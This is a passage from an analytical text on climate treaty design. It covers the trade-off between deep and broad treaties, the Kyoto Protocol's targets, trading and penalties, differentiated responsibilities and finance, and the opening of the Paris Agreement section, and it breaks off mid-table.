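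A simple model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut them, but each does even better if it cheats while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5%. With the values Downs and colleagues chose, even a threat to end the treaty permanently can support a cut of no more than about 37%.

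The examples fit this pattern unevenly. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building, so complying was easy. Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution worsened. Tanker owners, by contrast, broke limits on discharging oil at sea for more than two decades. They began to comply after governments agreed in 1978 to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and to let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day.

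The Montreal Protocol is a more doubtful example. Downs and colleagues called it shallow because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states had ratified it. But producers may have cut early because they saw the protocol coming, and measuring from ratification would leave those cuts out of the treaty's effect. The label "shallow" also fits the halving agreed in 1987 better than the complete phase-out that followed. Downs and colleagues conceded that technology, prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They preferred to study enforcement because governments know how to increase it.

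### Wide membership or strict terms

If deep commitments are hard to sustain, a treaty might do better to leave out the states that resist them. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, makes this argument. In its model, states vote on a single policy that applies to all members. Each reluctant state that joins moves that policy towards weaker terms, so a treaty should start with the most committed states and admit others only as they become willing to meet its standard.

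Suppose that ten states each produce a tenth of the world's emissions. Two will accept a cut of at most 2%, four will accept 10% and four will accept 30%. If all ten must agree on the same figure, they can agree on no more than 2%. A club of the eight more willing states could set 10%, which would cut world emissions by 8% even if the other two did nothing. A club of the four most willing could set 30%, which would cut world emissions by 12% even if the other six did nothing.

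However, higher emissions elsewhere may offset part of a club's cut. When members burn less fuel, the world price falls, which encourages outsiders to burn more, and some factories may move abroad. The last column of the table assumes that these effects offset half of each club's cut.

| Agreement | Cut by each member | Cut in the world total | After leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten states, one figure | 2% | 2% | 2% (no outsiders) |
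| Club of eight | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Club of four | 30% | 12% | 6% |

Both clubs still do better than the universal deal. The club of eight would do worse only if leakage exceeded 75%, and the club of four only if it exceeded about 83%. The advantage is less secure if the cut a state will accept depends on who else joins. The four most willing states might refuse to cut by 30% while their competitors did nothing. If leakage offset half of their cuts, each would need to cut by more than 10% for the club to beat the universal deal.

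With the same numbers, a 10% cut would pass under a two-thirds voting rule, because eight of the ten states would vote for it. If the two outvoted states complied, the world total would fall by 10%, but if they left, the result would be the club of eight.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from requiring every state to accept the same figure. If each of the ten states makes the cut it is willing to make, the total falls by 16.4%, more than under any of the other deals, and there is no leakage to states outside the agreement. The European governments similarly set separate national limits in their 1994 sulphur protocol.

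Adding a reluctant state can even lead the others to do more. In one of Gilligan's examples, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two. A treaty among the first four cuts the world total from 6 units to about 3.5. If the fifth joins, the total falls to about 2.2, and the original four emit 0.84 units between them instead of 1.47. The four accept deeper cuts because they also benefit from the fifth state's cut, so whoever proposes the treaty can ask more of them before they would prefer no deal.

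This result depends on generous assumptions. If any invited state refuses, no treaty forms in that round, which removes the temptation to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, and in his example the fifth state would have been better off outside a treaty among the other four. Most real treaties enter into force without waiting for everyone. In his model, members also punish a cheat by temporarily suspending their own cuts, which framework conventions do not provide for. Allowing different commitments therefore removes one reason to keep reluctant states out, but it does not ensure that those states will join or comply.

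The few statistical comparisons across treaties have found little sign of a trade-off between strict terms and wide membership at founding. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, raises the possibility that one emerges later, as new members join a body that decides by consensus. In that case, letting states take on different commitments would solve only part of the problem, because a state with the lightest duties could still veto a change to everyone else's. Downs and colleagues themselves wrote in the 1996 article that they "do not know" whether states must choose between strict terms and a wide community.

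### A stronger treaty or none

Stoddard, Anderson, Capstick and colleagues (2021), in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, asked why global carbon dioxide emissions were 60% higher than in 1990 despite three decades of political effort. They reviewed research on nine subjects, including climate governance, the fossil fuel industry, geopolitics, economic thinking and inequality, and found that power played a role in all of them. The 60% increase shows that the climate convention did not stop emissions from growing, but not that it made them grow faster, because the world economy also expanded enormously in those years and we cannot observe what emissions would have been without the treaty.

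Their explanation also both supports and weakens the entrenchment argument. Powerful interests may have used the convention to delay action, as the history of rule 42 suggests. But if they were powerful enough to do that, they could probably have blocked a stricter treaty too. When the review came out, Stoddard said that deadlocks in the climate talks had generally resulted from geopolitical considerations settled long before the negotiators met, whatever the faults of the convention's design.

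Whether the UNFCCC entrenched inaction depends on what governments would have done without it in 1992. The United States would not accept a binding limit on emissions. The European Community had already promised to return its carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, so a club of committed states was at least conceivable. But when the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992, it made the tax conditional on similar measures by other industrialised countries. Those countries did not follow, and the Community never adopted the tax. This suggests that even the most willing governments would have offered less in a small club than they said they wanted from a universal treaty.

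A better voting rule may have been easier to get than a stricter target. The committee that negotiated the convention could decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort, though Carbon Brief notes that it never did. The committee could have written the same rule into the treaty in 1992. Instead, the question passed to the COP, which needed consensus to settle it. With a majority rule in the treaty, the oil exporters might have refused to join, and the other governments would have had to decide whether a treaty without them was worth having.

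## The Kyoto Protocol: binding targets and the road to Copenhagen

The climate parties moved quickly to negotiate binding limits on emissions, despite having no voting rule. The Berlin Mandate of 1995 set the third COP, in Kyoto in December 1997, as the deadline. It ruled out new commitments for developing countries, on the principle that rich countries should act first.

Negotiators call this design "targets and timetables" because each listed state must meet a negotiated limit by a set date. The European Union initially proposed a 15% cut by 2010, while the United States offered only to return to 1990 levels. The EU also wanted all developed countries to adopt the same mandatory policies, but Thompson records that most of the others resisted. The final text set a limit for each listed state but let it choose how to meet it, and gave eight kinds of policy as examples.

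Governments settled the emission limits on the last night of the talks. For 2008–2012, the EU accepted a limit 8% below 1990 levels, the United States 7%, and Canada and Japan 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and Australia could go 8% above its own. Governments set these limits by bargaining rather than by formula, and some also obtained special rules. Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculate in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* that a clause on land use raised Australia's baseline by 31.6%. A later exemption for large industrial projects in small economies let Iceland leave out about 14% of its emissions.

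### Allowances, trading and project credits

The protocol turned each percentage target into a fixed number of allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. A state received five years' worth at once. After the period ended, it had to hand in one allowance for every tonne it had emitted, so low emissions in one year could offset high emissions in another.

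A country that expected to run short of allowances could buy them from a country with some to spare. It could also pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target, and that country would convert some of its own allowances into credits for the investor. Neither transaction changed the total that the developed countries could emit.

The Clean Development Mechanism did change the total. It gave credits for projects in developing countries, which had no emission limits, so every credit allowed a developed country to emit one more tonne. This did no harm if the project prevented a tonne of emissions. But a wind farm that a company would have built anyway prevented no additional emissions, and both the seller and the buyer of its credits gained from claiming otherwise.

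The United States had pressed for trading as a way to lower costs. The EU wanted states to make most of their cuts at home, and later proposed that they meet no more than half of their targets through trading and projects. It lost that argument too. The detailed rules, which the parties agreed in Marrakesh in 2001, required only that domestic action be a "significant element" of each state's effort.

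### The penalty

The compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which advised and helped states in difficulty, and an enforcement branch, which ruled on breaches. Under the UNFCCC decision that set out the procedure in 2005, experts first reviewed a state's emissions for the whole period. The state then had 100 days to buy any units it lacked. If it was still short, the enforcement branch would hear its case and declare it in breach. Hearings were public unless the branch decided otherwise. A state could appeal only on the ground that the branch had denied it due process, and the appeal succeeded only if three-fourths of the parties voting agreed to override the branch.

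A state that exceeded its limit had to submit a plan for meeting its next target and lost the right to sell allowances. The committee also deducted 1.3 tonnes from the state's next allowance for every tonne over the limit. The extra 0.3 tonnes works like interest on a loan, at about 5.4% a year if the state repays after five years. The rules contained no fines or trade sanctions.

Environment Canada's *A Climate Change Plan* (2009) explains that Canada's target was based on an earlier estimate of its 1990 emissions and did not change when that estimate was revised down slightly to 592 million tonnes. The resulting allowance was 2,791,792,771 units, according to UNFCCC records. Point Carbon (2012), a carbon market analysis firm, estimated that Canada would have ended the period 502.5 million units short, having emitted 18% more than its allowance.

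| Step | Calculation | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 emissions used for the target | | 594 |
| Yearly limit after a 6% cut | 594 × 0.94 | 558.4 |
| Allowance for 2008–2012 | 558.4 × 5 | 2,792 |
| Estimated shortfall | | 502.5 |
| Deduction from the next allowance | 502.5 × 1.3 | 653 |

If Canada had then accepted the same yearly limit for the eight-year second period, the deduction would have reduced its allowance for the period from 4,467 million tonnes to 3,814 million, or about 477 million a year. Canada had been emitting about 659 million a year, so it would have had to cut its emissions by 28% on average or buy allowances to cover the difference.

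This penalty is severe on paper, but a state has a second allowance only if it agrees to one. It can refuse a new target, which leaves nothing to deduct from, or insist on a target that is 653 million tonnes looser, which cancels the deduction. It can also miss the second target and carry a larger deduction into a third period, or leave the protocol on a year's notice. Losing the right to sell allowances matters little to a state that has none to spare. The penalty was also legally doubtful, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences and the parties had adopted these by an ordinary decision.

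Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced on 12 December 2011 that the country would withdraw from the protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. Environment Canada had expected a ruling on the country's compliance only after it filed its final report in 2014, so Canada left before anyone could find it in breach. According to IISD (2011), Kent argued that the protocol would not work because it did not commit the United States or China to any cuts. Maclean's reported his claim that leaving would save $14 billion in penalties. The protocol imposed no fines, so this was probably the price of the allowances Canada would have had to buy. Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) gives a similar sum, $13.6 billion, as the cost of meeting the country's obligations.

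The committee had more power over states with emission allowances to sell. It suspended Bulgaria from trading in 2010, and Romania and Ukraine in 2011, because of faults in their emissions records. All three had large surpluses, and each corrected its records and regained the right to trade within a year.

### The Senate's conditions and Russia's leverage

The United States had rejected the protocol long before Canada left. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting new, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Berlin Mandate had already ruled out new commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's administration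 signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would not submit it either.

This decision gave other governments unexpected power over whether the protocol entered into force. Under Article 25, at least 55 parties to the convention had to ratify it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. By Thompson's figures, the United States accounted for 36.1%, the EU for 24%, Russia for 17.4%, Japan for 8.5% and Canada for 3.3%. Without the United States, the others could reach at most 63.9%, and without Russia as well, only 46.5%. Even Japan could stay out only if all the remaining countries ratified, which would have given 55.4%.

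Russia had expected to make money from the protocol by selling emission allowances. Its emissions had fallen far below their 1990 level when its industry collapsed along with the Soviet Union, but the protocol allowed it to return to that level. Critics called the surplus allowances "hot air" because Russia had made no effort to earn them. According to Morel and Shishlov, negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it. When the United States left, most of that demand disappeared and the expected price fell.

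Russia asked for compensation. In Bonn in July 2001, governments had agreed to let it count toward its target up to 17.6 million tonnes of carbon absorbed each year by its managed forests. At Marrakesh that November, Russia threatened not to ratify, and the other governments raised its limit to 33 million. Most states had limits of less than 1 million. Japan and Canada had already used their leverage to get generous terms. The EU gave way because it had staked its reputation on saving the protocol. Thompson estimates that these concessions on forests and farmland weakened the average target from 5.2% below 1990 levels to about 2%.

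Even then, Russia delayed for another three years. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Parliament approved the protocol that autumn, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after it was adopted.

### Compliance with and without purchased credits

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) checked the final figures for the 36 countries that took part throughout the first period. Based on their own emissions alone, 27 stayed within their limits and nine did not: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1% of the yearly emissions that the protocol limited. When purchased allowances and credits are included, all 36 complied.

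As a group, the countries emitted an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limit, which shows how easy the limit was to meet. Hot air accounted for 2.2 billion tonnes and the rules on forests and other land for 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part and emitted as much as they actually did, the margin would have been 1 billion tonnes smaller. None of these changes alone would have put the group over its limit. But with both North American countries in and the hot air removed, Morel and Shishlov estimate that the group would have exceeded its limit by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, more than project credits could have covered. The financial crisis also helped, since developed countries' emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

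Downs and his colleagues had warned about this kind of record, in which high compliance partly reflects undemanding rules. But that does not mean the targets had no force. Japan could have left as Canada did, but it stayed and bought the units it needed. An EU law limited emissions from power stations and factories and let their owners use Kyoto credits. Companies and governments in the 15 states that shared the EU's original target bought more than a billion project credits from abroad.

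### The successor talks

The first targets expired at the end of 2012, and the protocol contained none for later years. The parties began to discuss a second set in Montreal in 2005. At Bali in December 2007, they opened parallel talks under the convention, so that the United States could take part, and set the Copenhagen COP in December 2009 as the deadline for both. Developing countries also agreed to discuss actions of their own to limit emissions, which others could measure and verify.

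At Copenhagen, governments still disagreed about what kind of agreement they were negotiating. Most developing countries wanted a second round of Kyoto targets with deeper cuts for rich countries. The United States refused to join Kyoto and wanted a single agreement that would also hold China to its promises. Japan, Russia and Canada were reluctant to accept new Kyoto targets that left out the two largest emitters. The EU offered to cut its emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30% if others made comparable efforts.

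China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% from 2005 levels by 2020, and India offered 20–25%. Because their economies were growing fast, both could keep these promises while their emissions rose. Neither would make its promise legally binding, and China resisted international checks on measures it paid for itself. China also opposed a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, which would have implied a limit on China's own emissions. Small island states wanted a binding treaty and a limit on warming of 1.5°C.

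President Obama had little room to offer more. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate had not voted on it. He offered to cut emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, dependent on new legislation. That was only about 4% below the 1990 level.

A group of fewer than 30 leaders and ministers drafted a short document, the Copenhagen Accord, in the last two days, with the official texts still full of disputed passages. Obama settled the final points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The Accord endorsed a 2°C limit on warming and invited each government to write down its own target or actions by the end of January 2010. Developed countries promised nearly $30 billion in aid for 2010–2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The Accord contained no negotiated limits on emissions and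 no deadline for a treaty.

When the other governments saw the text, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, some because a small group had written it in private and some because it was too weak. Because the COP decides by consensus, it could only "take note" of the Accord, acknowledging it without approving it. About 140 governments later said they supported the Accord, but it had no formal standing under the convention. The consensus rule does not explain why the Accord was weak, since the large emitters had dropped binding targets from the text before the six countries could object.

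### What survived at Cancún and Doha

Most of the Accord became official within a year. Depledge describes the Accord as the basis of the Cancún Agreements of 2010, in which the COP adopted the 2°C goal and agreed to review it periodically, because vulnerable countries wanted 1.5°C. The parties also recorded the national pledges, agreed on more regular reporting and set up the Green Climate Fund to help developing countries. These were all COP decisions, and the pledges had no penalties.

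Binding targets continued for a much smaller group of countries. Japan, Russia and Canada had said in 2010 that they would not accept new ones, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Canada pulls out of Kyoto Protocol* (2011). At Durban in 2011, the EU agreed to a second Kyoto period in return for talks on a new treaty that would cover every country. The parties amended the protocol at Doha in 2012 to set the new targets for 2013 to 2020. By then, as AirClim (2025) notes, the EU produced over 85% of the emissions that the targets covered.

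The Doha meeting also dealt with hot air. Morel and Shishlov estimated that states could carry over as many as 7 billion unused units. The parties did not limit the carry-over, but they limited its use and prevented states without a new target from selling their surplus to states with one (Carbon Market Watch, 2013). These restrictions hurt Russia most. Russia objected, but the president of the meeting declared the package adopted.

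The amendment needed acceptance by 144 parties, three-fourths of the protocol's total, and reached that number only in October 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the final day of the period it governed. If the committee had penalised a state for missing its first target, the deduction would have come from an allowance that had no legal force until that day.

### Three explanations of the failure

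The simplest explanation is American politics. If the United States had ratified, the remaining developed countries could have met the threshold without Russia, and Russia would have had a buyer for its surplus and much less power to demand concessions. Canada would also have lost one of its main arguments for leaving. On this view, Kyoto is weak evidence about protocols in general, because the plan depended on 67 votes in the US Senate.

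But other governments shared the Senate's reasons. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 but did not meet its target under either Liberal or Conservative governments. Japan met its first target but refused a second. The Senate's main complaint, about developing countries, also suggests another explanation, that the protocol covered too few states. Morel and Shishlov calculate that the countries with targets in 1997 produced 39% of world emissions in 2010, or 24% without the United States and Canada. Even if the whole original group had met a 5% target, world emissions would have been only about 2% lower, and growth elsewhere could soon have outweighed that.

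AirClim, an environmental group that still favours binding economy-wide targets, accepts that Kyoto covered too few countries and complains of "too many cheap tricks and loopholes". If coverage was the problem, a binding protocol can still be a sensible second step, provided it includes a plan for adding the remaining countries. The Montreal Protocol included such a plan, setting later limits for developing countries in the same treaty. Kyoto set no date or income level at which a country would take on a target. But wider coverage was probably not achievable in 1997, since developing countries opposed even an article on voluntary commitments, and the chairman dropped it on the last night.

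The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why states might refuse to join a treaty regardless of its coverage. No authority can force a state to stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to be "self-enforcing", which means that each state must do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $30 and prevents $50 of damage worldwide, $5 of it in the country itself. The world gains $20 from the cut but the country loses $25, so the country has a reason to make the cut only if other states can reward it for doing so or punish it for refusing. Kyoto's only real punishment was a deduction from an emissions allowance that the country could decline to accept.

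David Victor, a political scientist, added in *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) that governments were promising something they did not control. Emissions depend on economic growth and fuel prices, so no government in 1997 could know whether its target for 2008–2012 would be trivial or very expensive to meet. Russia's surplus and Canada's shortfall support his argument. Victor preferred letting governments sell extra permits at an agreed price, which would cap the cost of complying.

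The group would have met its total limit even with the United States and Canada included, so the common reading of Barrett and Victor, that the targets were too strict, is wrong about the total. The targets were strict for particular countries, which could have complied only by making expensive cuts at home or paying Russia and Ukraine for reductions that had already happened. Canada's withdrawal fits Barrett's argument closely. Japan's purchases fit it less well, though its refusal of a second target suggests its willingness to pay was limited.

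Of the three explanations, this one most weakens the idea that a binding protocol is the natural second step. Legal force adds little if a state can avoid the consequences by leaving, and a binding target may deter some states from joining. Barrett thought that later agreements should give states their own reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and the equipment standard for oil tankers had done. He therefore proposed replacing economy-wide targets with joint research and technical standards, which become more attractive to each country as others adopt them.

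## Common but differentiated responsibilities

Kyoto exempted developing countries from emission targets because of a principle already in the convention. Under Article 3.1 of the United Nations climate convention of 1992, parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. Every party has to do something, but some have to do more than others. Lawyers call this differentiation. The United States accepted the wording but tried to limit its legal effect. Depledge gives the example of a footnote saying that the titles of articles are there only to help the reader. It was meant to play down the title of Article 3, "Principles".

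### Past contribution, ability to pay and need

The convention gives three grounds for treating countries differently. The first is past contribution to the harm. The preamble notes that most historical and current emissions came from developed countries. The second is ability to pay, which the phrase "respective capabilities" covers. The third is the need for development. The preamble says developing countries' share of emissions will grow as they meet their social needs, and Article 4.7 calls development and the end of poverty their "first and overriding priorities".

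All three grounds lead to much the same answer for Germany or Bangladesh, but they conflict for Qatar. Qatar's total past emissions are small because it has few people, which suggests a light duty. But it is also one of the richest countries in the world per person, which suggests a heavy duty, and it can hardly cite poverty as a reason for a lighter one. Even its past contribution looks large when measured per person, because its emissions per person are among the world's highest. Article 3.1 does not rank the grounds or specify how to measure them, so each government can stress whichever suits it.

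### From a principle to two lists

To apply the principle, the negotiators had to decide which countries were developed. According to Depledge, they could have used national income, historical emissions or emissions per person. They chose membership of the OECD because it was simple and spared them from judging individual countries. Annex I lists the OECD's members in 1992 and the more developed of the former communist countries. Annex II lists only the OECD members, which also have to provide funding to developing countries. In practice every other country counts as developing, a term the convention does not define.

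The convention has no graduation rule to move a country to Annex I, the stricter list, once its income or emissions pass a set level. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed off Annex I. Depledge considers the lists less rigid than people often assume, since the parties amended Annex I in 1997, 2009 and 2011. But those amendments only updated names or added members and associates of the European Union, and other developing countries had no reason to object.

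Other developing countries objected when Argentina announced in 1998 that it wanted a voluntary emission target. They feared that one volunteer would make it harder for the rest to refuse. *The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer 2021) explains that neither the convention nor Kyoto provided for such a target outside Annex I, and that joining Annex I might have cost Argentina some of its development aid. Kazakhstan, whose bid to join Annex I also failed, eventually used a clause that let it declare itself bound by the Annex I duties without being on the list.

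Turkey wanted to be taken off both Annex I and Annex II. It had been listed as an OECD member, although it was at an earlier stage of development than the other members and had low emissions per person. It refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to take it off Annex II. It then no longer had to pay climate finance, but as an Annex I country it could not receive any either. In 2018 it asked to leave Annex I as well, without success. When it ratified the Paris Agreement in 2021, it declared that it was doing so as a developing country.

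### Emissions and incomes since 1992

The lists stayed almost the same while the world economy changed. The table gives approximate shares of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

| Countries | 1992 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Annex I | 64% | 32% |
| United States (in Annex I) | 23% | 13% |
| China | 12% | 32% |
| India | 3% | 8% |
| Six Gulf monarchies | 2% | 3% |

In 1992 average income was below $400 a year in both China and India. By 2024 it was more than $13,000 in China and about $2,700 in India. China also emits more per person than the European Union, so giving it the same exemption as Chad is hard to defend. India is a harder case because it is one of the largest total emitters but emits only about two tonnes per person, less than half the world average. The Gulf states are rich and emit a great deal per person, but their combined share of world emissions is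 small.

### Whether the lists hardened positions

Countries on the same list might support one another simply because they have similar interests. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) tests whether the lists had an effect of their own. It uses published reports of about 90 days of climate talks between December 2007 and December 2009 to count how often each of 173 countries and coalitions supported statements by nine of the most active speakers. It then controls for income, emissions, population, vulnerability to climate change and other characteristics, which was possible because the two groups overlapped in these respects. In 2007, for example, average income adjusted for prices was $6,830 in Ukraine, which was in Annex I, and $78,851 in Qatar, which was not.

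Membership of Annex I still made a measurable difference for seven of the nine speakers. Annex I countries supported the EU and Russia more often than similar countries outside the list, and supported China, India, Tuvalu, the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States less often. The largest effect was for Russia, at about four percentage points of its statements. Castro and colleagues also ran a stricter test that compared only countries with closely matching characteristics. That left about 39 countries, no more than eight of them from Annex I, and the effect was statistically significant for five speakers. The journal version (2014) concludes that the lists widened the divide between developed and developing countries.

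The study has no data from before the lists existed. It covers only meetings open to observers, while governments usually make the real decisions in private. Supporting a speaker is also very different from accepting or refusing an emission target. Castro and colleagues found no evidence that the effect on the outcome of the talks had been disastrous.

The 2021 study by Castro and Kammerer covers 58,461 agreements and disagreements between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. Two countries in the same group were 7% to 27% more likely to agree, depending on the group and the subject. Among developing countries, the effect was stronger when the subject was emission cuts, where their exemption was at stake. The effect did not grow over the years, which suggests that countries had not gradually come to identify with their group. Castro and Kammerer infer that developing countries stayed together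 mainly to protect the exemption.

If they are right, a graduation rule would have helped, as Castro and colleagues had suggested in 2012. With an income threshold, for example, Argentina could have taken on a target without setting a precedent for India.

### Three other ways to differentiate

Other treaties apply the principle without permanent lists, or hardly apply it at all.

| Treaty | Who has lighter duties | When the difference ends | Who pays |
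|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention and Kyoto | Every country outside Annex I | No date or threshold | Annex II countries, with no set amount |
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries that use little of the listed chemicals | At later deadlines set in the treaty | A fund financed by industrialised countries |
| Paris Agreement | Each country decides for itself, within broad guidance | When a country chooses to pledge more | Developed countries, and others if they wish |
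| Tobacco convention | Almost nobody | Does not apply | Mainly each party for itself |

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay was open only to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main listed chemicals per person. Because the delay had an end date, refrigerator makers in India knew that they would have to stop using CFCs, and roughly when. Castro and Kammerer report wide agreement among scholars that much of the protocol's success came from giving developing countries a delay and financial help but not a complete exemption. The help also cost much less than comparable help on climate would. The protocol's fund has needed at most a few hundred million dollars a year, because it had to replace a limited set of chemicals and not the world's energy supply.

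The Paris Agreement still refers to developed and developing countries but does not list them. Developed countries "should" make absolute emissions cuts across their economies, while the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Each government has to explain why it considers its self-chosen target fair. This self-differentiation let China and India make pledges without giving up their status as developing countries. The drawback is that no rule determines how much a country must do as it gets richer. Castro and Kammerer note that the old division is still visible in the talks.

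Under the tobacco convention, rich and poor parties have largely the same duties on matters such as health warnings and advertising. Uniform duties are easier to accept because a country that reduces smoking gets most of the benefit itself, in longer lives and lower medical costs, and a warning on a packet costs a government very little. By contrast, a country that closes a coal plant bears most of the cost, while the benefit to the climate is spread across the world.

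### Wide membership or later tightening

Without differentiation, the climate convention would probably not have reached 197 parties. In 1992 China and India had no reason to limit their growth to address a problem that other countries had mostly caused. The convention gave them only general duties, such as reporting, and promised them money to carry these out. It also meant that they were already part of the negotiations when their emissions became large.

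Poor countries' exemption later contributed to the US Senate's opposition to Kyoto and the deadlock at Copenhagen. By the time of Copenhagen, it covered the world's largest emitter. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which exempted none of them indefinitely. This suggests that wide membership required lighter duties for poor countries, but did not require a permanent list of exempt countries.

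Governments might not have been able to agree on a graduation rule in 1992. At Kyoto five years later, developing countries rejected even an article on voluntary commitments, and governments would have disputed where to set any threshold. China would also have resisted limits during its fastest growth under any system. Castro and colleagues measured an effect in addition to that of such interests, so the lists probably worsened an existing conflict rather than caused it.

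### Money as the price of participation

From the start, Article 4.3 of the convention has required the Annex II countries to pay the full agreed cost of developing countries' reports and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their other measures. An incremental cost is the extra cost of the cleaner option. If a coal plant costs $1 billion and a wind farm with the same output costs $1.2 billion, the incremental cost is $200 million. Article 4.7 adds that how far developing countries carry out their own duties will depend on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology. A developing country can therefore blame its inaction on missing finance, and governments have never agreed on how much is missing because the convention set no total.

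The first large finance goal, which came out of Copenhagen, was $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, developed countries reached it in 2022, two years late. In Baku in November 2024, the parties replaced it with a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, which appears in the decision only as an amount that "all actors", including private investors, should work towards. The $300 billion may come from public and private sources, and includes loans. With inflation of 3% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would be worth about $217 billion in 2024 money.

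The old lists also affected who had to pay. Developed countries wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute, but none of them is on Annex II, and the Baku decision only encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily. The United States, the largest economy on Annex II, will no longer be required to pay under the convention once its withdrawal takes effect.

### The court's reading

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties concerning climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The court found that the Paris Agreement legally requires developed countries to provide climate finance. The agreement does not state an amount, but the court held that they must provide enough to allow the agreement's temperature goal to be met. It added that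 what is enough can be judged by what developed countries can afford and what developing countries need. The opinion gives developing countries a stronger argument for finance, but it does not set a specific sum they could claim.

The court held that the principle creates no new duties but guides how to interpret existing ones. It described a range of countries instead of two groups. The most developed states, which have contributed significantly to past emissions, are at one end, and the least developed, which have contributed very little, are at the other. States that have developed considerably since 1992 are in between, and some of them now emit a great deal and have the means to act. The court said that a country's status "is not static" and that its duties grow as it gets richer. Limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

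This reading leaves little legal basis for treating the 1992 lists as a permanent guide to who must cut emissions. But the court did not name the countries in between, and no institution has the power to classify them. The court also confirmed that historical responsibility still counts, citing an estimate that 58% of all human greenhouse gas emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990. Both sides can therefore quote the opinion. Bansard, who leads the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* team covering the talks, thought it might give new momentum to efforts to apply the principle.

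Finance was still in dispute at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. The parties adopted decisions on a climate finance work programme and on the Adaptation Fund, but could not agree on guidance for the Global Environment Facility, which distributes some of the convention's money. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, call the adopted decisions weak and blame resistance from developed countries. Their publisher, the Third World Network, generally takes the developing countries' side. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries found the proposed overall text inadequate on finance, particularly on a commitment to triple adaptation funding. Those countries also objected to the EU's carbon charge on certain imports.

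According to Chatterjee and Kung, many developing countries would still have accepted the text, but the EU insisted on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, and the parties adopted no overall text. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) also reports widening rifts over equity and historical responsibility. But developing countries were divided among themselves on fossil fuels. Some small island states and least developed countries backed the EU's demand, while the Arab Group, the African Group and others opposed it.

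## The Paris Agreement: national pledges and five-yearly review

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the treaty behind the talks at Antalya, on 12 December 2015. Unlike Kyoto, it lets each state set its own commitment, and the parties periodically review the total, a design known as pledge and review. The Copenhagen Accord had already relied on self-chosen pledges, and Paris put them into a treaty with a timetable for renewing them. Governments ratified the agreement quickly because none had to accept a limit that others had negotiated. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

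### The five-year cycle

Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each party to submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), renew it every five years and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it. No article requires the party to succeed. A government that promises a 30% cut, makes an honest attempt and manages 10% has therefore probably complied. Failing to submit a plan is a breach.

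| Article | Subject | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and 4.9 | Submitting an NDC and renewing it every five years | Yes |
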